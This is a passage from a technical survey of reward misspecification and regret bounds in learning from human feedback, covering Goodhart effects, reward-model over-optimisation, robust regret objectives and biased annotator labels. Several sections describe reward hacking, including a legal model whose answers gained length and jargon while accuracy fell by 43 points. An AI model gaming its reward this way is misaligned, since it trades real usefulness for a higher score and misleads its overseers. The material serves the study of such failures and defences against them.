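Independence matters here because an error that averages zero at every level of true reward isn't enough. In one of the paper's examples, the true reward has a standard normal distribution. Answers with a true reward between −1 and 1 have a random error with a standard deviation of 2, and R̂ scores the others correctly. Almost all of the highest learned rewards then go to mediocre answers with large positive errors. However strictly we select for learned reward, the average true reward of the selected answers can't end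 up above 1.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, though Starling's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring sequences found one with a reward of 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These results are evidence about rewards rather than errors, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

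The theorem shows that harmful policies with a low KL divergence exist, but training may not find them. Limiting the range of the learned reward rules out heavy tails, but losses can still be large, as in the example with one bad answer, where all the rewards lie between 0 and 1.

### Goodhart's law in MDPs

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, this usually means that the true reward rises at first as an agent optimises R̂, and then falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the pattern geometrically.

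Let ρ^π(s, a) be the expected number of times policy π takes action a in state s, with later steps discounted. The value of a policy is then linear in these numbers:

J_R(π) = Σ_{s,a} ρ^π(s, a) · R(s, a)

The possible vectors ρ form a shape with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. An algorithm that always moves in the direction of steepest increase in R̂ goes straight until it reaches a face, then follows it. Each change of direction can turn the algorithm away from R.

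A bandit with three arms shows this. The learned rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0, and the true rewards are 0.3, 1 and 0. The algorithm starts by choosing each arm with equal probability.

| Stage | Probabilities of the arms | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Arm 3 reaches zero | 0.56, 0.44, 0 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| End | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

At first the algorithm mostly moves away from arm 3, which has low learned and true rewards. After that, it can raise the learned reward only by moving from arm 2 to arm 1, which lowers the true reward.

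Karwowski and colleagues propose an early-stopping rule. It requires an upper limit θ on the angle between R and R̂, after removing the parts that don't affect comparisons between policies. In a bandit, this means subtracting the average reward of the arms. The algorithm stops before the first step from π_i to π_{i+1} for which

[J_R̂(π_{i+1}) − J_R̂(π_i)] / ‖ρ^{π_{i+1}} − ρ^{π_i}‖ < sin(θ) · ‖R̂‖

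where ‖R̂‖ is the length of R̂ after the same removal. The left-hand side is ‖R̂‖ times the cosine of the angle between R̂ and the step. If that angle is more than 90° − θ, some reward function within θ of R̂ makes an angle of more than 90° with the step, so the step would reduce it.

In the bandit, the angle between R and R̂ is 54° and ‖R̂‖ is 0.75, so the threshold is 0.60. The learned reward rises by 0.75 per unit of distance in the first stage and by 0.14 in the second. The rule therefore stops when arm 3 reaches zero, where the true reward is highest along this path. The agent still loses 0.39 compared with always choosing arm 2, but it would have lost 0.70 if it had continued.

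The rule can also stop too soon. If R̂ had been exactly right and θ set too cautiously, stopping there would have lost 0.09 with no benefit.

Karwowski and colleagues tested 30,400 combinations of small environments and rewards, including grids, trees and random MDPs with up to 512 states. They made each proxy reward by mixing the true reward with an unrelated random one. In 19.3 percent of cases, the true reward rose at first and then fell. That share depends on how they generated the proxies, so it isn't an estimate for real applications. Early stopping prevented every drop, but lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The experiments gave the stopping rule the correct angle θ, and its guarantee no longer applies if the assumed upper limit on θ is too low.

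### Distances that bound regret

The angle in the stopping rule belongs to a family of distances between reward functions called STARC metrics. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes how to compute one:

1. Remove from each reward function the parts that don't affect the ranking of policies.
2. Divide each by its length, so that the scale of the rewards doesn't matter.
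3. Measure the distance between the results and halve it.

According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a distance near 0 means the two reward functions rank policies in nearly the same order, and a distance near 1 means they rank them in nearly the opposite order. For the three-armed bandit, the distance is 0.45.

*STARC* (2023) proves that its distances between reward functions give both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret. Two rewards therefore rank policies similarly if and only if the distance between them is small. Any other distance that gives both bounds differs from a STARC metric by at most constant factors.

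Average error lacks this property. In the example with one bad answer, making that answer more likely raises a policy's learned reward and lowers its true reward. The two reward functions rank all policies in opposite order, so their STARC distance is 1, the maximum, although the average error is 0.001.

Computing a STARC distance requires both the learned and the true reward function. Researchers can use the distance to compare reward-learning methods on test problems, but developers who don't know the true reward would have to estimate it, for instance from expert judgments.

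### Measured over-optimisation

Researchers usually measure the effect in language models by replacing human labellers with a "gold" reward model, whose scores they treat as the true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) established this design. The gold model labels comparisons, a proxy reward model learns from the labels, and a policy optimises the proxy. Researchers can then plot the gold and proxy rewards as the policy moves away from its starting point.

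The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. For policies trained by reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward fitted the formula

d · (α − β log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy model and the amount of comparison data. By this formula, the gain peaks when log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero when log d = α/β. The gain is therefore gone once the KL divergence reaches e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak.

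Larger reward models and more data made the decline less steep. A larger policy performed better overall but gained less from optimisation, and its gold reward peaked at about the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward, so in their setup the penalty gave no better trade-off than stopping earlier.

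The same formula fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of gold rewards and found that the formula's typical prediction error was half that of a quadratic curve.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies trained from models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They used information theory to derive an upper limit on performance, and the law they fitted based on that limit explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation.

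Two experiments from 2026 found large gaps in more specialised tasks. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from a rubric, a list of criteria that a model checks. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and fell to about 28 percent by step 600, when the proxy score had reached 72 percent. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

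*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model that became worse at legal questions during training. On 320 test questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Meanwhile, the answers grew longer and included more citations and legal jargon. Accuracy on a separate set of 84 questions had already dropped from 50 to 33 percent between training steps 15 and 45, when the logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. This small study of one model suggests that a low KL divergence is not enough to show that a policy is safe.

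The true reward doesn't always rise and then fall as selection becomes stronger. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is too high by the same amount for every answer does no harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which the true reward has at most one turning point, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In the example with one bad answer, it falls from the start.

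Errors among the best answers do the most harm. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) proves this for proxies that distort the true reward by a fixed function. A proxy that is inaccurate for high-reward answers may work well at low KL divergence, but its win rate collapses as the policy concentrates on those answers. A reward model can therefore score well on typical comparisons and still be a poor target for optimisation.

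Developers can also collect new comparisons from the trained policy and retrain the reward model on them, which improves coverage of the behaviour the policy now produces. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the last.

### Optimising for worst-case regret

Another approach is to choose a policy that does reasonably well under every plausible reward. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compare two ways of doing this. For one prompt, they treat a reward function as plausible if its absolute differences from R̂ add up to at most δ over all answers. A learner can then maximise its lowest value under any plausible reward, or minimise its highest regret, which compares it with the best policy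 under the same reward. They prove that the highest regret of a policy π is

δ + max_i (R̂_i − δπ_i) − Σ_i π_i R̂_i

where R̂_i is the learned reward of answer i and π_i is its probability.

Take three answers with learned rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and let δ = 1.

| Policy | Probabilities | Lowest value | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the learned reward | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Maximises the lowest value | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
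| Minimises the highest regret | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

The policy that maximises the lowest value splits its choices equally between the top two answers, although R̂ scores one of them clearly higher. Minimising regret makes more use of that ranking. As δ grows, the policy spreads over more answers, and for very large δ it approaches equal probabilities.

A language model has too many possible answers to calculate the regret objective exactly, so Wang and colleagues approximate it by adding a bonus to the rewards of sampled answers. They let δ grow with the KL divergence from the reference policy, since R̂ becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from it. In their experiments, this method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43. The standard training algorithms GRPO and PPO peaked at 1.27 and 1.20, and maximising the lowest value peaked at 0.79. Reaching these peaks in practice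 also requires knowing when to stop training.

Minimising worst-case regret doesn't protect against every error. Suppose the example with one bad answer has 1,000 possible answers, and δ = 1, the exact size of the error. The policy that minimises worst-case regret still always gives the bad answer and loses 0.9, because any of the other 999 answers might be much better than R̂ indicates, and spreading probability over all of them barely reduces the regret from missing the right one. The policy that maximises worst-case value gives every answer equal probability and loses only 0.0009.

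## Regret bounds when the learner sees only comparisons

In most of the examples so far, the errors in R̂ were fixed and the learner could only try to avoid them. A learner that keeps collecting comparisons can correct its errors. Suppose its annotators sometimes pick the worse answer, but their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward R. The learner's estimates then improve as comparisons accumulate, and its regret depends on how quickly they improve and on which answers it compares.

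### Three ways to measure the loss

In dueling reinforcement learning, the learner runs two policies in each round, π_t¹ and π_t², and sees only which of the two resulting episodes the annotator prefers. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, charge the learner for the average loss of the two policies:

Regret(T) = Σ_t [J_R(π*) − ½(J_R(π_t¹) + J_R(π_t²))]

Here T is the number of rounds. For a language model, an episode is a single answer to a prompt.

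Developers often report a win rate instead, which is the probability that an answer from the trained policy beats one from the reference policy. The loss is then the highest possible win rate minus the trained policy's win rate. Theorists of RLHF often use the KL-penalised objective, J_η(π) = J_R(π) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)/η, and measure the loss relative to the policy π_η that maximises it.

The best policy can differ between the three measures. The table uses the earlier example, with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and treats the rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 as the true rewards.

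| Policy | Loss in true reward | Loss in win rate | Loss in penalised objective (η = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| π_η for η = 5 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Always answer 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

A learner that settles on π_η keeps losing 0.13 of true reward in every round.

Win rate and true reward can also rank policies differently, because a win rate can't exceed 100 percent. Suppose the reference policy always gives an answer with reward 0. A policy that earns 10 half the time and 0 otherwise has an average reward of 5 and wins 75 percent of comparisons. A policy that always earns 3 has a lower average reward but wins 95 percent.

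Pacchiano and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the probability that one policy beats another as a logistic function of the difference in their average scores. Their preference regret is based on how often π* would beat the two policies the learner ran and involves no fixed reference policy. They prove that if all scores lie between −1 and 1, preference regret is between 0.13 and 0.5 times the regret in true reward, so the two grow at the same rate.

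### Turning comparisons into rewards

One way to learn from comparisons is to convert them into rewards and give these to an ordinary algorithm. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, propose an interface that does this:

1. The interface runs a random policy once and keeps the episode as a baseline.
2. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new episode, the interface checks whether all reward functions that still fit the data nearly agree on how much better the episode is than the baseline.
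3. If they do, the interface returns that difference, and no annotator has to do anything.
4. If they don't, annotators compare the episode with the baseline many times. The interface converts the share of wins into a difference in reward and discards the reward functions that don't fit.

The baseline's own reward remains unknown, but a constant shift of this kind doesn't affect regret.

The conversion depends on annotators making mistakes. An annotator who never makes one reveals only the order of the outcomes, which isn't enough to choose between a policy that always produces the middle outcome and one that produces the best or the worst with equal probability. Wang and colleagues prove that the optimal policy can remain undetermined when comparisons are noiseless, or when they are noisy and the learner doesn't know the link function, which converts the difference in reward between two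 outcomes into the probability that an annotator prefers one to the other.

If the link function is known, an algorithm that tolerates small errors in the rewards needs no more episodes than it would with observed rewards. Wang and colleagues combine the interface with UCB-VI and have annotators compare single actions in single states. Finding a policy with a gap of at most ε then takes about H³SA/ε² episodes and H²S²A²/(α²ε²) comparisons, where α is the smallest slope of the link function. The earlier example that needed 320,000 episodes would require 2.56 million/α² comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms.

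Pacchiano and colleagues let annotators compare whole episodes. An episode's score is linear in d known features and needn't be a sum of rewards for single steps, so the best policy may depend on everything that has happened in the episode. In each round, the learner estimates the feature weights by maximum likelihood and keeps every policy that could still be optimal. From these, it runs the two policies whose difference in score is most uncertain. UCB can learn about the arm it ranks highest by pulling it, but comparing an arm with itself gives no information. Running two different policies that both look good provides information while adding little regret.

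The leading term of the regret bound is (d/α)√T. If the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, the bound has further terms that also grow like √T.

Comparisons cannot improve on √T in the worst case. In the earlier two-world argument, where Δ is the gap between the two arms, each observed reward from the uncertain arm added 2Δ² to the KL divergence between the worlds. Each comparison of the two arms adds only about Δ²/2, so the learner needs about four times as many observations to tell the worlds apart.

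### Why a logistic link can be expensive

The factor 1/α can be very large. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the link function σ is logistic, and its slope at x is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). When one answer is far better than the other, it wins almost every time, and its win rate barely depends on how much better it is.

| Difference in reward | Chance that the better answer wins | Slope | Comparisons needed for a typical error of 0.1 |
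|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 950 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 2.2 million |

If differences in reward can be as large as H, α is about e^(−H), so the factor 1/α in the regret bound grows exponentially with H. For H = 10 it is about 22,000, and its square, which appears in the number of comparisons, is about 485 million. The dependence on H is even worse than the table suggests, because the bounds don't account for the lower noise in lopsided comparisons. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, 1/α is only about 5.

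A learner can sometimes reduce the number of comparisons it needs by comparing answers of similar quality. Suppose six answers have rewards of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. To estimate the total difference of 10 with a typical error of 0.1, the learner needs about 24,000 comparisons if it compares each answer with the next, rather than the 2.2 million it would need if it compared only the first and last.

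### Logarithmic regret under a KL penalty

Regret in the penalised objective can grow far more slowly than √T. Zhao and colleagues prove a bound of order ηd log T, where d now measures the complexity of the class of possible reward functions. (It is the eluder dimension, roughly the number of times that new data can surprise a learner that has fitted all the earlier data. The bound also contains the logarithm of the number of reward functions in the class.)

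The two-armed bandit from the discussion of lower bounds shows how this is possible. Its arms differed by 0.005, and an agent that flipped a coin for 10,000 rounds had a regret of 25. If we add a KL penalty with η = 1 and a reference policy that chooses each arm half the time, the best policy under the penalised objective chooses the better arm with probability 0.501, so flipping a coin is almost optimal. Its penalised loss, KL(π ‖ π_η)/η, is about 0.000003 per round, or 0.03 over the 10,000 rounds.

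An error of e in the learned reward can increase regret by up to 2e per round without a penalty, but a small error increases it by at most about ηe²/2 with one. Errors typically shrink to about 1/√t after t rounds. Over T rounds, the sum of 1/√t is about 2√T and the sum of η/t is about η log T, so a million rounds give about 2,000 without the penalty and 14η with it.

This requires the errors to shrink on the answers that matter for the loss. A learner gets data only about answers it gives, so it may get little data about an answer whose reward it underestimates. Optimism solves this problem because, if the estimated rewards are never too low, the loss is at most η times the average squared error under the learner's own policy, which also collects the data.

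Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, bound the regret for A arms with observed rewards. The nth pull of an arm adds about η/n to the regret, so each arm adds about η log T over T rounds. They prove an upper bound of order ηA log²T that holds with high probability, and a lower bound of order ηA log T when η is well below √(T/A). When η is above √(T/A), the penalty is too weak to help, and the best possible rate is again √(AT), up to logarithmic factors. With ten arms and a million rounds, this threshold is about 316. In their simulations, regret grew like √T without a penalty, while regret with a penalty grew more and more slowly, especially for small η.

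Zhao and colleagues also assume that the learner observes rewards, and that the true reward function takes values between 0 and 1 and belongs to the learner's class. They state without proof that their results extend readily to comparisons, and note that an earlier bound for comparisons had an additional factor of e^η.

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, prove logarithmic regret directly for Bradley–Terry comparisons. They keep the assumptions of rewards between 0 and 1 and a finite class that contains the true reward, and they allow other penalties besides the KL divergence. An f-divergence has the form

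D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y) · f(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Choosing f(x) = x log x gives the usual KL divergence, and f(x) = −log x gives the KL divergence with the two policies exchanged. The theorem covers both of these, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and a mixture of KL and chi-squared. It doesn't cover total variation or chi-squared alone, since these lack the closed-form optimal policy that the proof needs.

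The regret bound is of order η · c_f · d log T, where the constant c_f depends on the penalty. For the usual KL divergence, c_f is 1. For the KL divergence with its arguments exchanged, c_f is the largest factor by which an optimal policy can raise the probability of an answer relative to the reference policy. For example, if one answer has reward 1, all others have reward 0, and the reference policy gives the rewarded answer 1 percent of the time, this factor is about 90 for η = 10. Bounds for different penalties can therefore grow at the same rate in T but differ greatly in size.

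The algorithm of Wu and colleagues needs an exploration bonus, which is hard to compute for a large model. They also propose a method without one, whose final policy has a penalised loss of order 1/T. Another method, published in 2025, repeatedly fits the reward and computes the best policy for it under the KL penalty. Ji and colleagues list its regret as of order ηe^(2η)d log T. The method relies on the randomness of its policy to keep trying every answer, and that randomness disappears quickly as η grows. The factor e^(2η) is about 7 for η = 1 and about 22,000 for η = 5.

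### Choosing which answers to compare

Even optimistic algorithms can choose uninformative comparisons. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) studies three such algorithms. The known regret bounds for these algorithms grow like √T but contain factors exponential in η·r_max, where r_max is the largest possible reward.

One of them, VPO, draws both answers from its current policy. Consider three answers with rewards of 1, 0 and 0 and equal probabilities under the reference policy. With probability 4/9, the first comparison doesn't include the good answer, so the learner has no data about it. VPO's optimism favours reward functions under which some policy does much better than a fixed comparison policy. If that comparison policy mostly gives the good answer, VPO estimates the good answer's reward as 0 and that of one of the bad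 answers as r_max. It then gives the good answer with probability at most e^(−η·r_max), so nearly all its comparisons are between the two bad answers. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 0.16, VPO loses at least 0.5 per round for e^(η·r_max)/2 rounds, which is about 243 million rounds if η·r_max is 20.

Drawing one of the two answers from the reference policy, as the other two algorithms do, is the obvious remedy, but it can make good answers hard to tell apart. Suppose the reference policy nearly always gives an answer with reward 0, and two rare answers have rewards of 10 and 8. Both beat the common answer more than 99.9 percent of the time, so these comparisons hardly show which is better. The learner can then lose at least 0.01 per round for about 11,000 rounds, with probability at least 1/64.

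Li and Yan's own algorithm compares an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy. The opponent improves as the learner does, which helps to avoid lopsided comparisons. They write β for 1/η, and their bound on the penalised regret is of order

κ^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2))

times a factor polynomial in r_max, log T and the number of answers. The exponent is 2/3 for β = 1 and approaches 1/2 as β tends to zero. For InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained on human feedback, the best β was reportedly between 0.01 and 0.02, which gives an exponent of about 0.505 or less.

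The constant κ measures how badly the reference policy can disagree with annotators. When annotators strongly prefer one answer to another, the reference policy must give the better answer at least 1/κ times the probability of the worse one. A large κ is harmless when β is small. For example, when β is 0.02, a κ of one million contributes a factor of only 1.3. The theorem covers only a single prompt with a finite list of answers.

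For β = 1, T^(2/3) is much worse than log T, although both bounds concern the penalised objective. Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential factors must worsen the rate in T, but they leave open whether their rate is the best possible. Wu and colleagues' bound seems to count against the conjecture when rewards lie between 0 and 1, because it is logarithmic in T and, for the usual KL penalty, has no factor exponential in η. It doesn't settle the conjecture for wide reward ranges, where the slope of the link function becomes tiny.

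### Regret that stops growing

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that the total regret of the simple method without bonuses stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs, under a different measure called temperature-zero regret. In each round, this is the difference in true reward between the best answer and the answer with the highest learned reward. It doesn't include the losses from the answers that the learner samples from its randomised policy.

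The theorem assumes that the true reward function belongs to a compact class, and that under every function in the class, the best answer to each prompt beats all the others by at least some fixed margin. The learned reward then either ranks the right answer first or differs from the true reward by a detectable amount. Because rewards are bounded, the KL penalty keeps every answer's probability above a fixed fraction of its reference probability, so informative comparisons keep arriving. The chance of ranking a wrong answer first falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so its sum over all rounds is finite. If the chance is e^(−t/100) after t rounds, the expected total is about 100 mistakes.

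This doesn't contradict the logarithmic Lai–Robbins bound, because that bound includes the loss from trying inferior arms, which temperature-zero regret omits. The fixed margin also excludes the hard problems used to prove the √T bound, because the gaps in those problems shrink as T grows.

In the three-answer example with η = 5, a learner that has identified answer 3 as the best has no further temperature-zero regret, but if it keeps sampling from π_η, it loses about 127,000 in true reward over a million rounds. Kang argues that temperature-zero regret is the relevant measure when developers use the reward model to select answers after training. If users instead receive answers sampled from the policy, they bear the loss in true reward.

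### From penalised regret back to true reward

Logarithmic penalised regret doesn't contradict the √T lower bound either, because that bound concerns the true reward. Let C = KL(π* ‖ π_ref), averaged over prompts. The penalised value of π* is J_R(π*) − C/η, and π_η does at least as well, so

J_η(π_η) ≥ J_R(π*) − C/η

For any policy π, J_R(π) is at least J_η(π), because the penalty is never negative. Subtracting gives

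J_R(π*) − J_R(π) ≤ [J_η(π_η) − J_η(π)] + C/η

The loss in true reward is therefore at most the penalised loss plus C/η. In the three-answer example, C is log 10 ≈ 2.3, so the extra term is 0.46 when η = 5. The actual loss of π_η is 0.13.

Over T rounds, a learner with a penalised regret of order ηd log T has a regret in true reward of at most about

ηd log T + TC/η

A small η makes the first term small and the second large. The best choice is η = √(TC/(d log T)), which gives

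2√(C · d · T · log T)

The regret is again of order √T, apart from the logarithm. The penalty doesn't make it easier to find the policy with the highest true reward.

For example, with ten arms that have equal probabilities under the reference policy, rewards between 0 and 1, and a million rounds, C is 2.3 and we can set d = 10. Ignoring constants, η = 10 gives a penalised regret of about 1,400, but the second term is about 230,000. At η = 129, both terms are about 17,800, so the total is about 35,700. As Ji and colleagues point out, an algorithm with logarithmic penalised regret might not have the best ordinary regret. To achieve the best ordinary regret, the learner has to weaken the penalty as the number of rounds grows.

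The same conversion works when the optimistic algorithm of Wu and colleagues learns from comparisons, provided that rewards lie between 0 and 1. It works poorly for the greedy method, whose bound has the factor e^(2η), because η can grow only like log T. This makes the second term of order T/log T, which is barely sublinear. With ten arms and a million rounds, the best η is about 2.9, which gives a bound of about 930,000, close to the largest possible regret of a million.

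The conversion also requires C to be small enough. If the best answer to a prompt has probability e^(−100) under the reference policy, C is 100, and even η = 50 leaves an extra term of 2 per round, which is more than the whole range of rewards. If the reference policy never gives that answer, C is infinite and no choice of η helps. The inequality still holds with any other policy in place of π*, so the learner can compete with the best policy that stays reasonably close to the reference.

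## Biased feedback: how much regret it forces

The regret bounds for comparisons assume that annotators' mistakes are random and therefore average out as labels accumulate. But if annotators like long answers and pick the longer of two equally good ones 60 percent of the time, more labels only make the learner more certain of the 60 percent figure, when the correct one is 50. The regret this causes depends on how large the bias is, how long it lasts, and whether the learner can detect it.

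### A budget for bias

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, put a limit on the total bias. In each of K episodes, the learner runs its own policy once and a fixed reference policy once. Then M sources, which may be annotators, experts or other models, each label one of the two outcomes as better. An ideal source would prefer the learner's outcome with probability p*_k, which depends on the difference in true reward through a known link function. Source m prefers it with probability p_k^m instead. For every source, whatever policies the learner tries,

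Σ_k |p_k^m − p*_k| ≤ ω

With K = 10,000 and ω = 500, a source could be off by 5 percentage points in every episode, or by 50 points in 1,000 of them.

Shi and colleagues measure regret by win rate against the reference policy, not by true reward.

For any algorithm, there is a problem on which its regret is at least of order max(√(K/M), ω), up to logarithmic factors and with the bound capped at K. Each term has its own proof.

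The √(K/M) term comes from ordinary noise and applies even when ω is zero. The learner has to find the one action that beats the reference slightly more often than the others do. Each try produces M independent labels, so it adds M times as much to the KL divergence between two worlds as a single label would. With four sources and 10,000 episodes, the learner can't reliably detect an advantage of about 0.005, and missing it in every episode gives a regret of about 50.

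An example with two actions is enough to establish the ω term. In world 1, action 1 beats the reference with probability 0.55 and action 2 with probability 0.5. In world 2, these probabilities are swapped. Every source ignores the outcomes and flips a fair coin. The sources are then off by 0.05 when the learner takes the better action and exact when it takes the other, so their total deviation is at most 500. However many sources there are, their labels contain no information about which world the learner is in, so it takes the wrong action half the time, averaged over the two worlds. Its regret is therefore at least 250 in one of them.

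Regret can be sublinear in every such problem only if ω grows more slowly than K. The most natural kind of bias is persistent and doesn't meet this condition. Annotators who prefer long answers today will probably still prefer them next year, and if this shifts their choices by 5 percentage points in every episode, ω is 0.05K. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret against all biases of that size.

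If the learner knew that one source was unbiased, it could ignore the others. Then M = 1 and ω = 0, and the lower bound would drop from 500 to √K = 100.

### Why more annotators don't remove a shared bias

Averaging the labels of M independent sources divides the variance of the noise by M. It also averages their biases, which helps only if the biases differ. For two equally good answers, the longer one should be preferred 50 percent of the time. If half the annotators add 10 percentage points for length and the other half subtract 10, the average is right. If they all add 10, the average is about 60 percent with four annotators and even closer to 60 percent with 10,000.

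Extra sources therefore stop helping once the noise term, √(K/M), falls below the bias term, ω. With K = 10,000 episodes and ω = 20, the threshold is M = 25 sources. With ω = 500, the noise term is already smaller than the bias term with one source. Going from one source to four lowers the noise term from 100 to 50, but the bias term stays at 500.

A learner can also do much worse than the lower bound. Shi and colleagues state that regret can be of order min(ω√K, K) for a learner that pools all labels, treats them as unbiased and explores optimistically, with bonuses that allow only for random noise. The following figures use K = 10,000 and M = 4 and omit constants and logarithms.

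| Bias budget ω | Lower bound for any algorithm | Possible regret when pooling labels as unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 500 |
| 50 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 500 | 500 | 10,000 |

The proof of the pooling result is incomplete as written. Shi and colleagues show that their setting includes linear bandits with corrupted rewards, but they cite earlier work on such bandits for the rate ω√K without constructing an example.

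A two-action case shows how pooling can fail. Action 1 beats the reference 60 percent of the time, and action 2 beats it 50 percent. Whenever the learner tries action 1, all four sources prefer its outcome with probability 0.4, which is 0.2 too low. Suppose the learner runs UCB on the average label, with δ = 0.1 and a bonus scaled to the noise in that average. Over 10,000 episodes it tries action 1 only about 190 times, because action 1 looks worse. Each source's deviations add up to about 38, and the learner's regret is about 980.

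In this example, having more annotators makes the learner easier to mislead. With 100 annotators, the bonus is a fifth as large, so the learner tries action 1 only about 10 times, and a total deviation of 2 is enough to cause a regret of about 1,000.

### Allowing for the bias

If the learner knows ω, it can allow for the bias. In a bandit, the average label of an arm after n pulls is off by at most ω/n because of bias, so the learner can add ω/n to the usual bonus. By the same argument as for UCB, it then pulls an inferior arm with gap Δ only while

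Δ ≤ 2 · (noise bonus + ω/n)

So either the noise bonus is at least Δ/4, which can't stay true for many pulls, or n is at most 4ω/Δ. Each pull adds Δ to the regret, so pulls of the second kind add at most 4ω per arm. The bias thus adds a multiple of ω to the regret rather than multiplying it by √K.

The algorithm of Shi and colleagues extends this idea to problems in which features describe each episode. Labels for unfamiliar kinds of episodes influence the estimated reward most, so bias in them distorts the estimate most. The algorithm gives these labels less weight when it fits the reward and widens its confidence set according to ω. It then runs the policy with the highest plausible chance of beating the reference.

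With d features and known transition probabilities, its regret is at most of order

d√(K/M) + dω

This upper bound matches the lower bound in its dependence on K, M and ω, but not on d. With d = 10 features, K = 10,000, M = 4 and ω = 500, the upper bound comes to 5,500.

The abstract summarizes the bound as √(K/M) + ω, but this leaves out a large term that appears when the learner must also estimate the transition probabilities. For linear models, the theorem adds √(H²D³K), where D is the number of features that describe the transitions. More sources don't reduce this term, because they all label the same episode and the learner still sees each transition only once. For H = 10 and D = 10, the term is about 31,600 after 10,000 episodes, which is more than the largest possible regret, K. It drops below K only after 100,000 episodes.

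The guarantee also requires an assumed upper limit on ω. If the true ω is higher, the theorem bounds regret only by K. Shi and colleagues suggest a limit of √(K/M), because this doesn't worsen the rate. In the example, that limit would be 50, a tenth of the true ω, so the guarantee would not apply.

### A lower bound that shrinks with more labels

Gaikwad (2025), in the working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment: Why the Gap Always Wins*, studies feedback that is biased only on a fraction α of prompts, called hard prompts. Two worlds, + and −, have rewards that differ only on the hard prompts. Let g be the average loss, over all prompts, from following the best policy of the wrong world.

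A label on a hard prompt favours the truly better action with probability ½ + ε in world + and ½ − ε in world −. Labels on other prompts are fair coin flips, which doesn't matter for telling the worlds apart because their rewards agree there. After n rounds, the paper concludes, every learner has a suboptimality gap in one of the worlds of at least

(g/4) · exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε · artanh(2ε)

The proof compares two possible worlds. About nα of the n prompts are hard, and each label on a hard prompt adds at most κ to the KL divergence between the worlds. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality converts the bound on the total divergence into a lower bound on the probability of error.

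If α = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, κ is about 0.02. The bound is then 0.20g after 1,000 rounds, about ten of which have hard prompts, and about 0.00001g after 50,000 rounds. A learner's loss can tend to zero without violating a lower bound that also tends to zero, so the theorem doesn't support the subtitle.

### What the labels look like in each world

Whether the loss itself tends to zero depends on the labels, and on this point the paper's definition is inconsistent with its proof. On a given hard prompt, suppose action 1 is better in world + and action 2 is better in world −. The label favours the better action with probability 0.55 in world + and 0.45 in world −, so it favours action 1 with probability 0.55 in both worlds.

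The better action and the direction of the bias both change between the two worlds, and these changes cancel. The labels therefore have the same distribution in both worlds, and the KL divergence is zero. The proof, however, uses the divergence between probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The table compares the definition with two modified versions.

| Version | Better action in world + and in world − | Chance that the label favours action 1 in + and in − | Consequence |
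|---|---|---|---|
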